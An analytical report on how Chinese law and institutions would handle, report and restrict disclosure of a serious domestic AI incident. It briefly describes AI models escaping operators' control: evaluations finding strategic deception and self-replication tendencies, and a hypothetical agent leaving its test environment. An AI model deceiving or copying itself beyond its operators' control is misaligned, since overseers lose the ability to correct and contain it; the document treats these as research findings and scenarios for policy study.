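# How China would be likely to handle and disclose a serious AI incident at home

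## How incident information moves in China

China is one of the two leading producers of advanced artificial intelligence, and a serious failure of a Chinese system could hurt people well beyond its borders. If one happened inside the country, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to share the news, with whom, and how quickly. Their decision matters abroad because other governments can respond only to incidents they know about. A foreign hospital will keep using a faulty Chinese model, and a foreign security agency will not look for copies of an escaped one, until they learn about the problem.

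Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised an early version of this worry in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They began with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, writing that a flawed reactor and a run of operator mistakes caused it, "authoritarian crisis bungling" made it worse, and the nuclear arms race drew attention away from the more mundane dangers of a power station. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said China might repeat this pattern because it combined a loose safety culture with a long record of mismanaged crises and "disaster amnesia", the state's habit of scrubbing accidents from public memory to avoid a backlash. She also said that Chinese whistleblowers had essentially no protection and that Beijing took more care to hide accidents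 than to prevent them.

That argument makes two claims, that AI accidents are more likely in China and that officials would hide them. The second could be true without the first, since a country might have few accidents and conceal every one. Drexel and Kelley based the second claim on epidemics, not AI, and wrote before Beijing added AI to its emergency planning. The Chernobyl comparison has since appeared in the Chinese press. In mid-2026 Global Times (2026), a Party-run newspaper, published a commentary by a scholar at a think tank close to the security services. The scholar asked how the industry could avoid a "Chernobyl moment" and wanted the developers of the most capable models to publish standardised safety reports.

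### The reporting chain

News of an incident passes from the site to the national Party and government leadership in Beijing through a fixed chain of offices. Two documents set out this reporting chain: the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), which is the general statute on disasters and accidents, and the National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in February 2025. The plan's text appears in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

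The firm or site where the event happens reports first. Under the plan, it must try to contain the damage and report truthfully to the local Party committee, government or responsible department, with updates as things develop. Anyone else who hears of the event must also report it, by calling the police on 110 or by other means. The county government then informs the next level up, normally a city, which informs the province, which informs the central government. Under Article 17 of the law, a county may skip a level when necessary and must use an online direct-reporting system where conditions permit.

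Two further rules aim to keep reports from being delayed or blocked. An event that could become grave must be reported to higher authorities immediately, however small it looks at the time. Officials also may not tell others to delay, falsify or conceal a report, or stop anyone from making one. According to *June 2024*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2024), this ban dates from the 2024 revision of the law. Legislators revised the law to fix weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed, so they presumably had real cases of blocked reports in mind.

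The ministry that takes over depends on the kind of event. The plan assigns network, data and information security incidents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services. Industrial accidents and natural disasters go to the Ministry of Emergency Management, and serious public-security incidents go to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

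AI has no category of its own in this division of labour. The phrase "AI safety" appears once in the plan, in a long list of things to monitor, near food safety and unusual financial movements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took the entry as a sign that AI was entering emergency planning, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found a call for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the planning documents for 2026 to 2030. Both readings seem fair, but inclusion in a monitoring list does not establish who is in charge. Someone must first classify an AI failure as a network incident, an industrial accident or a crime, and that decision determines which ministry leads. The choice is easy when a robot kills a worker, but hard when a model behaves strangely in a laboratory.

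Two more bodies would probably seek a role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms, industry and software vulnerabilities, and in December 2024 it set up an AI standards committee with a working group on safety. The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. If officials saw an incident as that kind of threat, information about it would likely move through security channels and reach fewer people.

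Provincial governments, in the middle of the chain, are supposed to report AI companies' failures to Beijing, but provinces and cities also want the companies they host to grow. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the economic aims of provincial governments and companies often override safety in practice.

### The four-level scale

Chinese law grades natural disasters, accidents and public-health incidents by how much harm they do and how far it spreads. The four grades, from least to most serious, are general, relatively large, major and particularly major. This scale does not cover crimes and terrorist attacks, which are graded under separate rules.

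An incident's grade determines who takes command. Counties handle general incidents, cities handle relatively large ones, and provinces handle the top two grades, though the central authorities make the main decisions when an event is particularly major. As a rough guide to the top grade, an older national plan for industrial accidents, *国家安全生产事故灾难应急预案*, sets the threshold at 30 people dead or missing, 100 poisoned or badly injured, 100,000 in need of urgent evacuation, or direct losses of 100 million yuan.

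Generative AI has its own severity scale, but only in guidance. In September 2025 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency-response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes the guide's four severity levels and ten incident categories, which include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

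Thresholds based on deaths and financial losses fit some AI failures badly. If a laboratory lost control of a model for an hour and then regained it, with no deaths or property loss, the event would barely register under the industrial-accident thresholds. The rule about incidents that could grow might still cover it, but only if someone judged that it could have grown, and a county official has very little to base that judgement on.

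### Internal reports and propaganda directives

Besides what reaches them through the reporting chain, leaders in Beijing read internal reports (*neican*, "internal reference"), which are restricted bulletins on matters the Party keeps out of the public press. The state treats them as secrets. According to AP's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, journalists and researchers write them for senior officials, and the reports regularly cover industrial accidents, corruption, strikes and public criticism. Xinhua, the state news agency, has long produced different bulletins for different levels of reader, reserving the most sensitive for about a dozen top leaders.

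These bulletins can bypass county and provincial governments, so a local government that withholds bad news can't be sure that a Xinhua reporter in town hasn't already reported it to Beijing. Research in The China Story found that internal publications kept running through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution because leaders found them useful.

It is harder to judge how well the internal reports work now. AP's main finding was that censorship had begun to reach them as well, and Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the agency that powerful leaders end up living in "cocoons". Outsiders can hardly check, since even Schoenhals, who wrote a study of the bulletin *Neibu Cankao*, found it difficult to get reliable information on it. A more basic limit is that a reporter has to notice something, and an incident inside a company's computing cluster does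 not draw reporters within the hour as a gas explosion does.

Propaganda directives go the other way, from officials down to the media. They are instructions to newspapers, broadcasters or online platforms on what to publish, what to delete and what to leave to official sources. The Party's propaganda departments issue them at several levels of government, and the CAC issues them for online content. The directives are confidential, so outsiders know them mostly from leaks.

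The 2025 plan also openly gives the propaganda system a role. When the central government runs the response, either the national emergency command or the Central Propaganda Department, working with the lead ministry, organises the release of all public information. The same passage requires officials to publish brief facts promptly and, as a rule, to hold a first press conference within 24 hours. Officials can meet these requirements and still choose what to leave out, so prompt disclosure is compatible with control over information.

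Local officials also put pressure on reporters, even those who work for the central state's own broadcaster. In March 2024, after a deadly gas explosion in Hebei province, a live broadcast on state television showed local officials shoving the station's reporters away from the site. The Straits Times' *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* reports that the semi-official journalists' association then rebuked the authorities, and city officials apologised.

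### Three audiences

Disclosure is at least three separate acts, because officials can report an incident to the centre, to the Chinese public or to foreign governments, and different people control each one. A county or a company largely determines what the centre hears. Propaganda officials shape what the public hears, and the centre decides what foreign governments are officially told.

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how much reports to the public can differ from reports to officials. In late 2019 the Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured readers that the new disease in Wuhan did not spread from person to person. AP found that Liao also wrote a confidential report warning senior officials that a mysterious and dangerous disease had appeared.

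Chinese authorities may be more willing to inform foreign bodies about an incident than to inform the public. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, they were in contact with the World Health Organization at about the time that police in Wuhan were acting against eight people for spreading rumours of a SARS-like pneumonia. DFRLab's *A reason for skepticism with China’s coronavirus comms*, written in January 2020, concluded that the government seemed readier to inform the international community than its own citizens. That was an early judgement, and contact with an international body does not establish that the body got the whole truth. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), could let Beijing alert Washington to an AI incident without telling the Chinese public.

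### Four types of serious AI failure

The companies at the bottom of the chain include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, which all signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. As of December 2026, the world's best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by a matter of months.

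Who learns of a failure first depends heavily on what has failed. Four types cover most of the serious possibilities.

**(a) A breach or outage of an AI service.** Users notice an outage as soon as the company's engineers do, and they complain online. An outside security researcher often discovers a breach before the company does. The CAC is the natural agency to lead the response, and measures issued in 2025 require companies to report serious network incidents to the state.

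**(b) Deaths or damage from an AI-controlled machine**, such as a car, a drone or a factory robot, would be hard for local officials to hide, because bystanders, police and hospital staff know within minutes and some can share the news by phone. The cause is easier to hide, because the evidence on whether the software was to blame is in the manufacturer's logs. An announcement could report a crash truthfully without mentioning the AI.

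**(c) Misuse of a model in a large attack.** The victim, for instance a bank or a power grid operator, usually notices first. If the victim is abroad, a foreign government could know before Beijing does. The developer may find traces in its records if the attackers used its online service, but it will probably see nothing if they ran downloaded weights on their own computers. Inside China, the police and the Ministry of State Security would both have a claim to the case.

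**(d) Loss of control inside a laboratory, with no outside victim yet.** Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Only the staff know about it, perhaps only a handful of them. The legal definition of an emergency includes events that could cause serious social harm, even if they have not yet done so, so the company may well have a duty to report. But reporting begins only if the company decides that the incident meets the definition.

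Regulators have few ways to find out about such a case for themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of public AI services that can influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A model still in development has not reached that stage. Some test results become public. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models and found warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. A government benchmark might eventually give officials their own information. The authorities had started building one by July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, but the concerns Chen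 mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, which are very different from a model that will not stop.

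## Rules that require incidents to be reported to the state

Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required companies in China to report events that endanger their networks, and later laws on data security and personal information added similar duties. Gong and Luo's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* notes that these laws lacked a common procedure, a standard way to grade incidents and a central place to report them. The CAC tried to fix this with the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Measures), issued on 11 September 2025 and in effect since 1 November. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the Measures create no new substantive obligations. Mostly they specify which office companies must report to and within how many hours.

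None of the 14 articles mentions AI, but they would still apply to many AI failures. The Measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications in it, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be almost anything, including an attack, a human mistake or a software defect. But because the definition requires harm, it may not cover AI systems that misbehave without causing any.

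### Who reports, and how fast

The duty falls on every network operator, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, including foreign companies operating in China. According to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, the law defines "network" as more or less any system of computers that stores, transmits or processes information, so an AI laboratory's computing cluster would surely count.

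The deadline for reporting an incident depends on who runs the network. Most companies have four hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), and the CAC's own questions and answers on the Measures confirm this. CADE Project's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* wrongly says that all network operators have one hour, or 30 minutes for the most critical events. The 30-minute limit applies to officials who pass a report upward.

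| Who has the incident | Who must hear first | Time limit | Onward report, for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The regulator that protects that sector, and the police | 1 hour | Regulator tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party or government body, or a unit directly under one | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
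| Any other network operator | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | Provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour, and other provincial departments at the same time |

These are maximum times, and the CAC expects reports sooner where possible. Gong and Luo say that the time is counted from when the operator discovers or learns of the incident. If everyone used all the time allowed, the national CAC would hear of a major incident five hours after its discovery at an ordinary company, and an hour and a half after its discovery at a power grid. Some of the confusion over deadlines may come from the 2023 draft, which set a one-hour limit. Justina Zhang (2025), in *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, calls the final four-hour limit a relaxation.

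A typical AI developer would presumably have four hours to report an incident, unless officials had designated its systems as critical infrastructure. If its model failed inside a power grid, the grid operator would have one hour to report it.

As the table shows, provincial officials must report major and particularly major incidents to Beijing, but the Measures do not require them to report relatively large ones. Beijing may still learn of these, because the reporting website, 12387.cert.org.cn, and one of the two WeChat channels belong to the national internet emergency centre, so national staff can probably see whatever a company files there. They would not see a report that a company made by telephoning a contact in the provincial office.

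An operator that suspects a crime must also promptly tell the police, and one in a regulated industry must follow that industry's reporting rules as well. Separate rules cover software vulnerabilities and incidents that involve state secrets. An operator's contracts with outside security and maintenance firms must require those firms to tell the operator promptly about any incident they find. Justina Zhang adds that such a firm may report the incident to the authorities itself if its client intends to hide it. The Measures encourage any organisation or individual to report serious incidents, so an employee could also report one.

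### The thresholds

Operators grade their own incidents using a guide attached to the Measures. The guide has the same four levels as the scale for disasters, and operators must report any incident graded "relatively large" or higher.

| Measure | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
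| Outage of critical infrastructure: whole system / main functions | 10 minutes / 30 minutes | 1 hour / 3 hours | 6 hours / 24 hours |
| People whose utilities, transport, medical care or shopping suffer | 100,000, or 30% of a city | 1 million, or 50% of a city | 10 million, or 50% of a province |
| Spread of illegal or harmful content after an attack on a website or platform | 1,000 shares or 10,000 views | 10,000 shares or 100,000 views | 100,000 shares or 1 million views |

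Sources disagree on two of these figures. Morgan Lewis puts the threshold for a major incident at 10 million affected people, the same as for a particularly major one, while Yang (2025), in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, puts it at 1 million. Yang's figure is more plausible because it keeps the steps between severity levels even. For the shortest reportable outage of critical infrastructure, Morgan Lewis and Yang both give 10 and 30 minutes. Justina Zhang gives 30 minutes and two hours, as does JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency commissioned from a Beijing law firm.

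Each level also has a catch-all for other incidents that threaten national security, social order, economic development or the public interest. This gives officials wide discretion after an incident but leaves companies with little guidance while it is happening.

The reporting thresholds for illegal content are much lower than the others. A data leak must affect a million people to meet its threshold, while illegal material on a hacked platform needs only 10,000 views. If an attacker made a popular chatbot produce banned political content, the company could reach the content threshold within minutes. Dangerously wrong medical advice given to the same number of users would not count toward that threshold.

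Morgan Lewis, Zhong Lun and JETRO all say that companies need not report incidents at the "general" level. Yang is more cautious, because the Measures contain no explicit exemption. Yang found only the top three levels on the official form on the reporting website, but the WeChat version that JETRO reproduces also has boxes for "general" and "other", so a company can apparently report a minor incident if it wants to.

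### What the reports contain

By the deadline, the operator must at least identify itself and the affected system, and report the incident's time, place, type and level, the harm so far and the steps it has taken. After a ransomware attack, it must also report the sum demanded and how and when the attackers want payment. The full list also includes the likely course of events, a preliminary view of the cause, leads on any attacker, plans for the response, requests for help and the state of the evidence. An operator that can't establish the cause or likely consequences in time may send the basic facts first and add the rest "in a timely manner".

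The official form defines that phrase as 72 hours after the first report. China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, gives 24 hours, but Justina Zhang says that this limit appeared only in the 2023 draft. Important new developments require a further report.

The operator must send a final report through the same channel within 30 days of closing the incident, covering the causes, the response, the damage, who was responsible, corrective measures and lessons. The draft had allowed five working days. Thirty days is a more realistic time to work out why a complex system failed, though it may still be too short for an AI model.

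If companies followed these rules, the authorities would know a good deal about a serious breach within days. They would have the most trouble establishing the cause, which matters most in an AI failure. A company can leave the cause blank at first, and officials would struggle to check it without access to the model and its logs.

### Penalties and leniency

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* reports that, under the Data Security Law, a company that fails to report risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), and the staff responsible risk 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. In grave cases, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. It also lets regulators bar individuals from senior posts.

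China also toughened its Cybersecurity Law in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to JETRO, regulators could previously fine a company for neglecting its security duties, including the duty to report, only if it refused to correct the problem or the neglect endangered security. Now they can fine a company for any violation. If a violation has serious results, such as a massive data leak, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million yuan for each person responsible.

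Operators that report an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or conceal it, face heavier punishment if this leads to serious consequences. Officials who break the reporting rules can also face sanctions. Article 11 allows regulators to reduce or waive punishment for an operator that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the damage and reported on time.

The leniency is discretionary, and an operator must meet every condition to qualify. Justina Zhang notes that the draft required only a company's best efforts to reduce harm, but the final text requires that the harm actually be reduced. So a company whose incident is going badly can't count on credit for reporting it, even though those are the incidents the authorities most need to hear about. The heavier penalties apply only when the consequences are serious, so a company that hides a failure with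 no victims takes a much smaller legal risk.

### Notice to users, the public and other countries

All the reports that the Measures require go to Chinese state bodies, and the national CAC then informs other departments. No one is required to inform the public or a foreign government. The CAC said that prompt reports help to stop damage from spreading and to prevent "adverse social impact", so part of their purpose is to let the authorities act before the public reacts.

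People whose data leaks have some rights under other laws. Article 29 of the Data Security Law requires companies to tell users promptly about a data security incident. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law is more detailed. If personal information has leaked or may have leaked, the company must notify both the regulator and the individuals, and explain what kind of information is involved, why it leaked, what harm could follow, what the company has done and how people can protect themselves.

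A company need not tell the individuals if its response has effectively prevented harm, although the regulator can order it to do so if it thinks harm is still possible. The company is the first to judge whether harm has been prevented, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that it has. Neither article requires a public announcement, but a notice to a million people would be hard to keep out of the news for long.

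Companies might also disclose incidents to investors. Cao Xingquan and Zhang Yongsen (2026), two legal scholars writing in the journal *证券法苑*, report that China's stock exchanges have begun to include cybersecurity in their disclosure guidelines for listed companies. They argue that voluntary disclosure has failed and that these companies should have to publish information on incidents, with some exceptions.

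### What the AI rules add

Several official documents have mentioned AI since early 2025, but they have added little to the duty to report incidents. The national emergency plan of February 2025 only lists AI safety among the things to monitor. The new Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to JETRO and to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the article places no direct obligations on companies.

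TC260's emergency-response guide of September 2025 is closer to the subject. AI Safety in China sorts the incidents it covers into three groups:

- harmful or illegal content, including instructions for hacking
- data security failures, such as leaks and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks on AI services, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops

The guide tells companies to grade an incident by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next level down includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guide also tells companies to set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and notify regulators of significant incidents. In an emergency, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the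 model.

These preparations are sensible, and some would help with more dangerous failures. But the guide does not mention loss of control, and as a practice guideline it lacks the force of the Measures. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document that reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is also guidance.

The omission probably reflects Chinese AI regulation's focus on services offered to the public rather than ignorance. Li Yan, who directs cybersecurity research at a leading national security think tank in Beijing, warned in 2025 about losing control of advanced, self-learning systems. A group of Chinese experts, including two lead drafters of proposed AI laws and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, described the focus on public services in *Science* that year. According to AI Safety in China's summary of their article, the rules exempt scientific research and the open release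 of models, which helps innovation. An accident during research may therefore fall outside the AI rules altogether.

Other countries have gaps too. In November 2026 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found stable incident-reporting arrangements in only 6.

### Two cases on the clock

Suppose a chatbot company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has stolen the records of 1.2 million users. At the same time, engineers at an AI laboratory notice that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has left its test environment and is running elsewhere on the laboratory's network. They shut it down by 10 a.m. The agent has damaged nothing and copied no data.

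The agent is hypothetical but plausible. In 2025 researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a threatened cut in computing resources. AI Safety in China reports that more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

| Time | Chatbot company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Learns of the theft; the clock starts | Notices the agent; no clock starts |
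| Monday, 1 p.m. | Last moment to report to the provincial CAC office | Nothing due |
| Thursday, 1 p.m. | Last moment to add the cause and likely consequences, if the first report went in at 1 p.m. | Nothing due |
| 30 days after the incident closes | Final report due | Nothing due |

**The data leak** is a relatively large incident, because 1.2 million falls between the thresholds of 1 million and 10 million. The company must also report it to the police, since data theft is presumably a crime, and must notify its users unless it can show that it has prevented any harm. The Measures do not require the provincial office to tell the national CAC.

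The incident would become major if investigators found that the thief had taken 10 million records or that direct losses had reached 20 million yuan. The provincial office would then have one hour to inform Beijing. Officials might also treat the 1.2 million private conversations as a mass leak of sensitive data, which the TC260 guide classifies as major.

The company has some room to delay because it can't apply the threshold until it has counted the victims, and at 9 a.m. it may know only that someone broke in. It could report at once and correct the figure later, as a cautious company would, or call the incident "general" until it finished counting.

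**The escaped agent** meets none of the numerical thresholds, because no personal information has leaked, no infrastructure has stopped and losses are close to zero. The catch-all for other threats to national security or the public interest covers only cybersecurity incidents, and the definition of such an incident requires harm. On the most natural reading, the Measures do not require the laboratory to report the agent.

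The laboratory could report voluntarily. The form that JETRO reproduces has boxes for a latent security risk and for an "abnormal incident", and either would fit. The broader duty under the Emergency Response Law might still apply, but there too the laboratory would make the first judgement.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the agent had broken into another company's server, the laboratory might have to report a suspected crime. If it had wrecked equipment or data worth 5 million yuan, the four-hour deadline would apply.

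### From written duties to conduct

The Measures make it easier to predict how a large company will respond to an obvious breach. The company knows which office to call and what it risks by staying silent, so its lawyers will probably tell it to report. If the breach later becomes public, investigators can compare when the company discovered it with when it reported it.

It is much harder to tell how often companies comply. The Measures do not require the CAC to publish the reports or disclose how many are filed, so outsiders have no total from which to estimate how many are missing. Cao and Zhang mention that the CAC penalised the ride-hailing company Didi and the academic database CNKI over cybersecurity problems, which shows that regulators do act against prominent companies, but outsiders can learn little from such cases about the incidents that regulators never heard of.

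Companies may not always follow the reporting rules, judging by their record with an older duty. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to classify their systems by importance and protect them accordingly. JETRO's guide, written more than eight years after that law took effect, says that many companies in China, including Japanese ones, still have not done so. Officials can check this by visiting a company and looking at its paperwork, but they have no comparable way to find an incident that a company has kept to itself.

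## Rules that restrict public disclosure

A company that reports an AI failure to the CAC on time has met its main duty under the Measures, but the police could question one of its engineers for posting the same facts online. Chinese law has no general ban on talking about accidents. Officials instead rely on rumour offences and secrecy law, and they often decide only afterwards whether someone broke the law.

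### The rumour offences

Police can punish someone for spreading a rumour without going to court. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers minor offences against public order, lets them impose fines and up to 15 days' detention (NPC Observer, *NPC Calendar*, 2025). The legislature overhauled the law in June 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026.

Article 29 (formerly Article 25) of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025) covers rumours. In English translation, it applies to anyone who deliberately spreads rumours, gives a false report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency, or sets out to disturb public order in some other way. The old version, which police in Yunnan province quoted in a 2025 notice, did not mention disasters or include the word "deliberately"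 before "spreading rumours". The new version covers more kinds of event, but as written it also requires police to show that the person meant to spread a rumour.

More serious cases fall under the Criminal Law. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) made it a crime to invent a report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spread it online or in other media, or to spread such a report knowing that it is false, but only if this seriously disrupts social order. Internet police in Sichuan reminded the public of the penalties after an earthquake in 2017.

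| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Article 29, minor circumstances | Up to 5 days' detention, or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $150) |
| Article 29, ordinary case | 5 to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Criminal Law, serious disruption of social order | Up to 3 years in prison, or a lighter criminal penalty |
| Criminal Law, serious consequences | 3 to 7 years in prison |

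### Early warnings that are partly wrong

The criminal clause does not define "rumour". Human Rights Watch warned in *China: New Ban on 'Spreading Rumors' About Disasters* (2015) that people could face prosecution for asking questions or reposting news about a local disaster. It noted that the authorities had already detained people who questioned official casualty figures or published other accounts of disasters, from SARS to the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin.

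Some Chinese lawyers want a narrower reading of the criminal rules on online rumours. The law article *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案* argues that courts should punish only false statements of fact, and only people who definitely knew that what they passed on was false. It would also exempt from punishment rumours that cause a stir online but no disorder offline.

Police seem to work from a looser standard. In a list of cases that Zhejiang Online (2025) carried in April, the usual evidence of harm is that a post drew attention and discussion and caused local panic. In one case, about a post claiming that a trafficking gang had killed three people, police cited only the attention and discussion. Most of the people on the list had apparently made up or embellished an event to gain followers, so few readers would sympathise with them.

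In other cases, the disputed posts had some basis in fact. In June 2025 floods washed over mining waste in Guangxi and antimony levels in a river rose. Posts then claimed that the water in two downstream cities, Zhaoqing and Yunfu, was undrinkable. Huanqiu's *今日辟谣(2025年6月27日)* (2025), a daily round-up of debunked claims, called this a rumour because official tests had found the water normal, but it also mentioned that both cities had started an emergency response. In 2026 Chongqing authorities took action against someone who had written that a shopping district had banned commercial photography and that special police were making arrests. The post exaggerated the city's actual restrictions on photographers who pestered tourists or blocked the street.

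The first person to report an accident is likely to get some details wrong. Suppose an engineer tells friends that a model has "escaped onto the internet", when it has actually copied itself to another server inside the company. The company did lose control of the model, but the engineer is wrong about how far it got. The police could truthfully call the message false, and the engineer could not easily prove the true part because the company holds the logs. Waiting for proof would be safer for the engineer but would make the warning much less useful.

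Something similar happened to the Wuhan doctors who wrote in December 2019 that patients had SARS, when the patients had a new, related coronavirus. The Library of Congress (2020) reported a Chinese law professor's view that the message from one of them, Li Wenliang, was inexact but not a rumour, and that Li had not intended to spread one.

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, took much the same position in public. On 28 January 2020 it published a commentary by a judge, Tang Xinghua, on its social media account. AFP's *China’s top court rebukes police for virus ‘rumour’ crackdown* (2020) described the commentary as a highly rare rebuke of the police. Tang wrote that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumour", since people would have put on masks and stayed away from the wild animal market. He also wrote, in Quartz's translation, that the authorities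 should tolerate such messages if the information is "basically true", the people spreading it have no malicious intent and they have caused no serious harm.

The engineer in the example would have a good case under that test. But the commentary was neither a ruling nor an official statement, as Quartz pointed out, so the police can ignore it. Tang also thought people should face criminal punishment for inflating death tolls to spread panic, or for "recklessly" disparaging the national government's handling of an epidemic. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court*, the Wuhan police replied the next day that they had only summoned the group for a talk and had not warned, detained or fined anyone.

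Formal guidance followed on 6 February, when the Supreme People's Court (2020), the national prosecutors and two ministries told officials how to handle crimes connected with the epidemic. It said that people who believed false information and passed it on without causing serious harm had not committed a crime. It also called for severe punishment of those who maliciously attacked the Party and the government. The guidance is more useful to a defendant than the commentary, but it concerns one epidemic, and police can still detain a person for ten days even if the guidance spares them from prosecution.

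### Who announces an emergency

Article 7 of the Emergency Response Law requires the responsible governments and departments to promptly publish information about an emergency. It bans anyone from inventing or knowingly spreading false information about the emergency, but it does not stop other people from publishing true information. However, it directs officials to issue corrections when they find "false or incomplete" information that could affect social stability, and early reports are nearly always incomplete.

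The rules on journalism are similarly mixed. Governments must support reporting and media scrutiny, but they must also "guide" the media. Once a local government has issued an alert about a coming disaster, Article 66 requires it to publish regular forecasts and manage reporting on them.

Under the law, the authorities first respond to false information with a warning and an order to correct it. If the consequences are serious, they can suspend an organisation's business or revoke its licence, a much greater threat to a news site or an AI company than a 1,000-yuan fine. The police can also impose penalties.

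The law's ban on obstructing reports protects only reports to the authorities. Article 95 provides for disciplining officials who conceal an emergency, block a report or publish false information, if there are consequences. It does not list stopping a witness from talking to a journalist or simply failing to publish information as punishable conduct. When officials fail to publish information, a higher office can only order a correction, but officials who fail to issue a required alert in time face discipline if harm results.

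After an AI failure, a government can require a company to hand over information needed for the response, and Article 83 requires the government to keep that information strictly confidential. This protects trade secrets and users' data, but it also gives officials a lawful reason to keep a developer's logs from the public. When the emergency is over, the government in charge must establish the causes and report them to the level above, but the law does not require it to publish them.

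### State secrets and work secrets

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May. Under the law, a state secret is a matter that concerns national security and interests and that only a limited group may know for a set time. The categories include defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and economic and social development, so some AI research could easily qualify.

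A private company cannot classify information as a state secret on its own authority. Party and state bodies, and institutions they authorise, classify information through their heads or staff the heads designate. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies can use the lower two. The 2024 revision added a rule that documents drawing on classified material take their classification from that material. It also requires public bodies to guard data that become secret when combined.

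The revision also brought work secrets into the law. These are matters that fall short of state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked, and the bodies that hold them must protect them under separate rules. Almost any embarrassing accident would meet that description. Leaking a work secret is less serious than leaking a state secret, but it can still end a career. The revised punishments law, for instance, provides for disciplining police officers who leak work secrets from a case.

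Technology firms must help enforce these rules. If a network operator finds a post that appears to leak a state secret, it must stop the post from spreading, keep the records and report it to the secrecy authorities, the police or the state security agencies. It must also assist their investigations and delete such material when they ask. Moderators will rarely know whether a post about a laboratory accident contains state secrets, and they run less risk by removing it.

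Officials could classify the details of an AI failure after it happened. If a model at a state-backed laboratory disabled part of the laboratory's own computing cluster, for example, officials would not need to classify the event retrospectively, because the investigation report would be a new document that they could classify as they wrote it. If the project was already secret, the report would probably be secret too. The national or provincial secrecy authorities settle disputes over whether something is a secret, and they may do so after someone has already talked about it.

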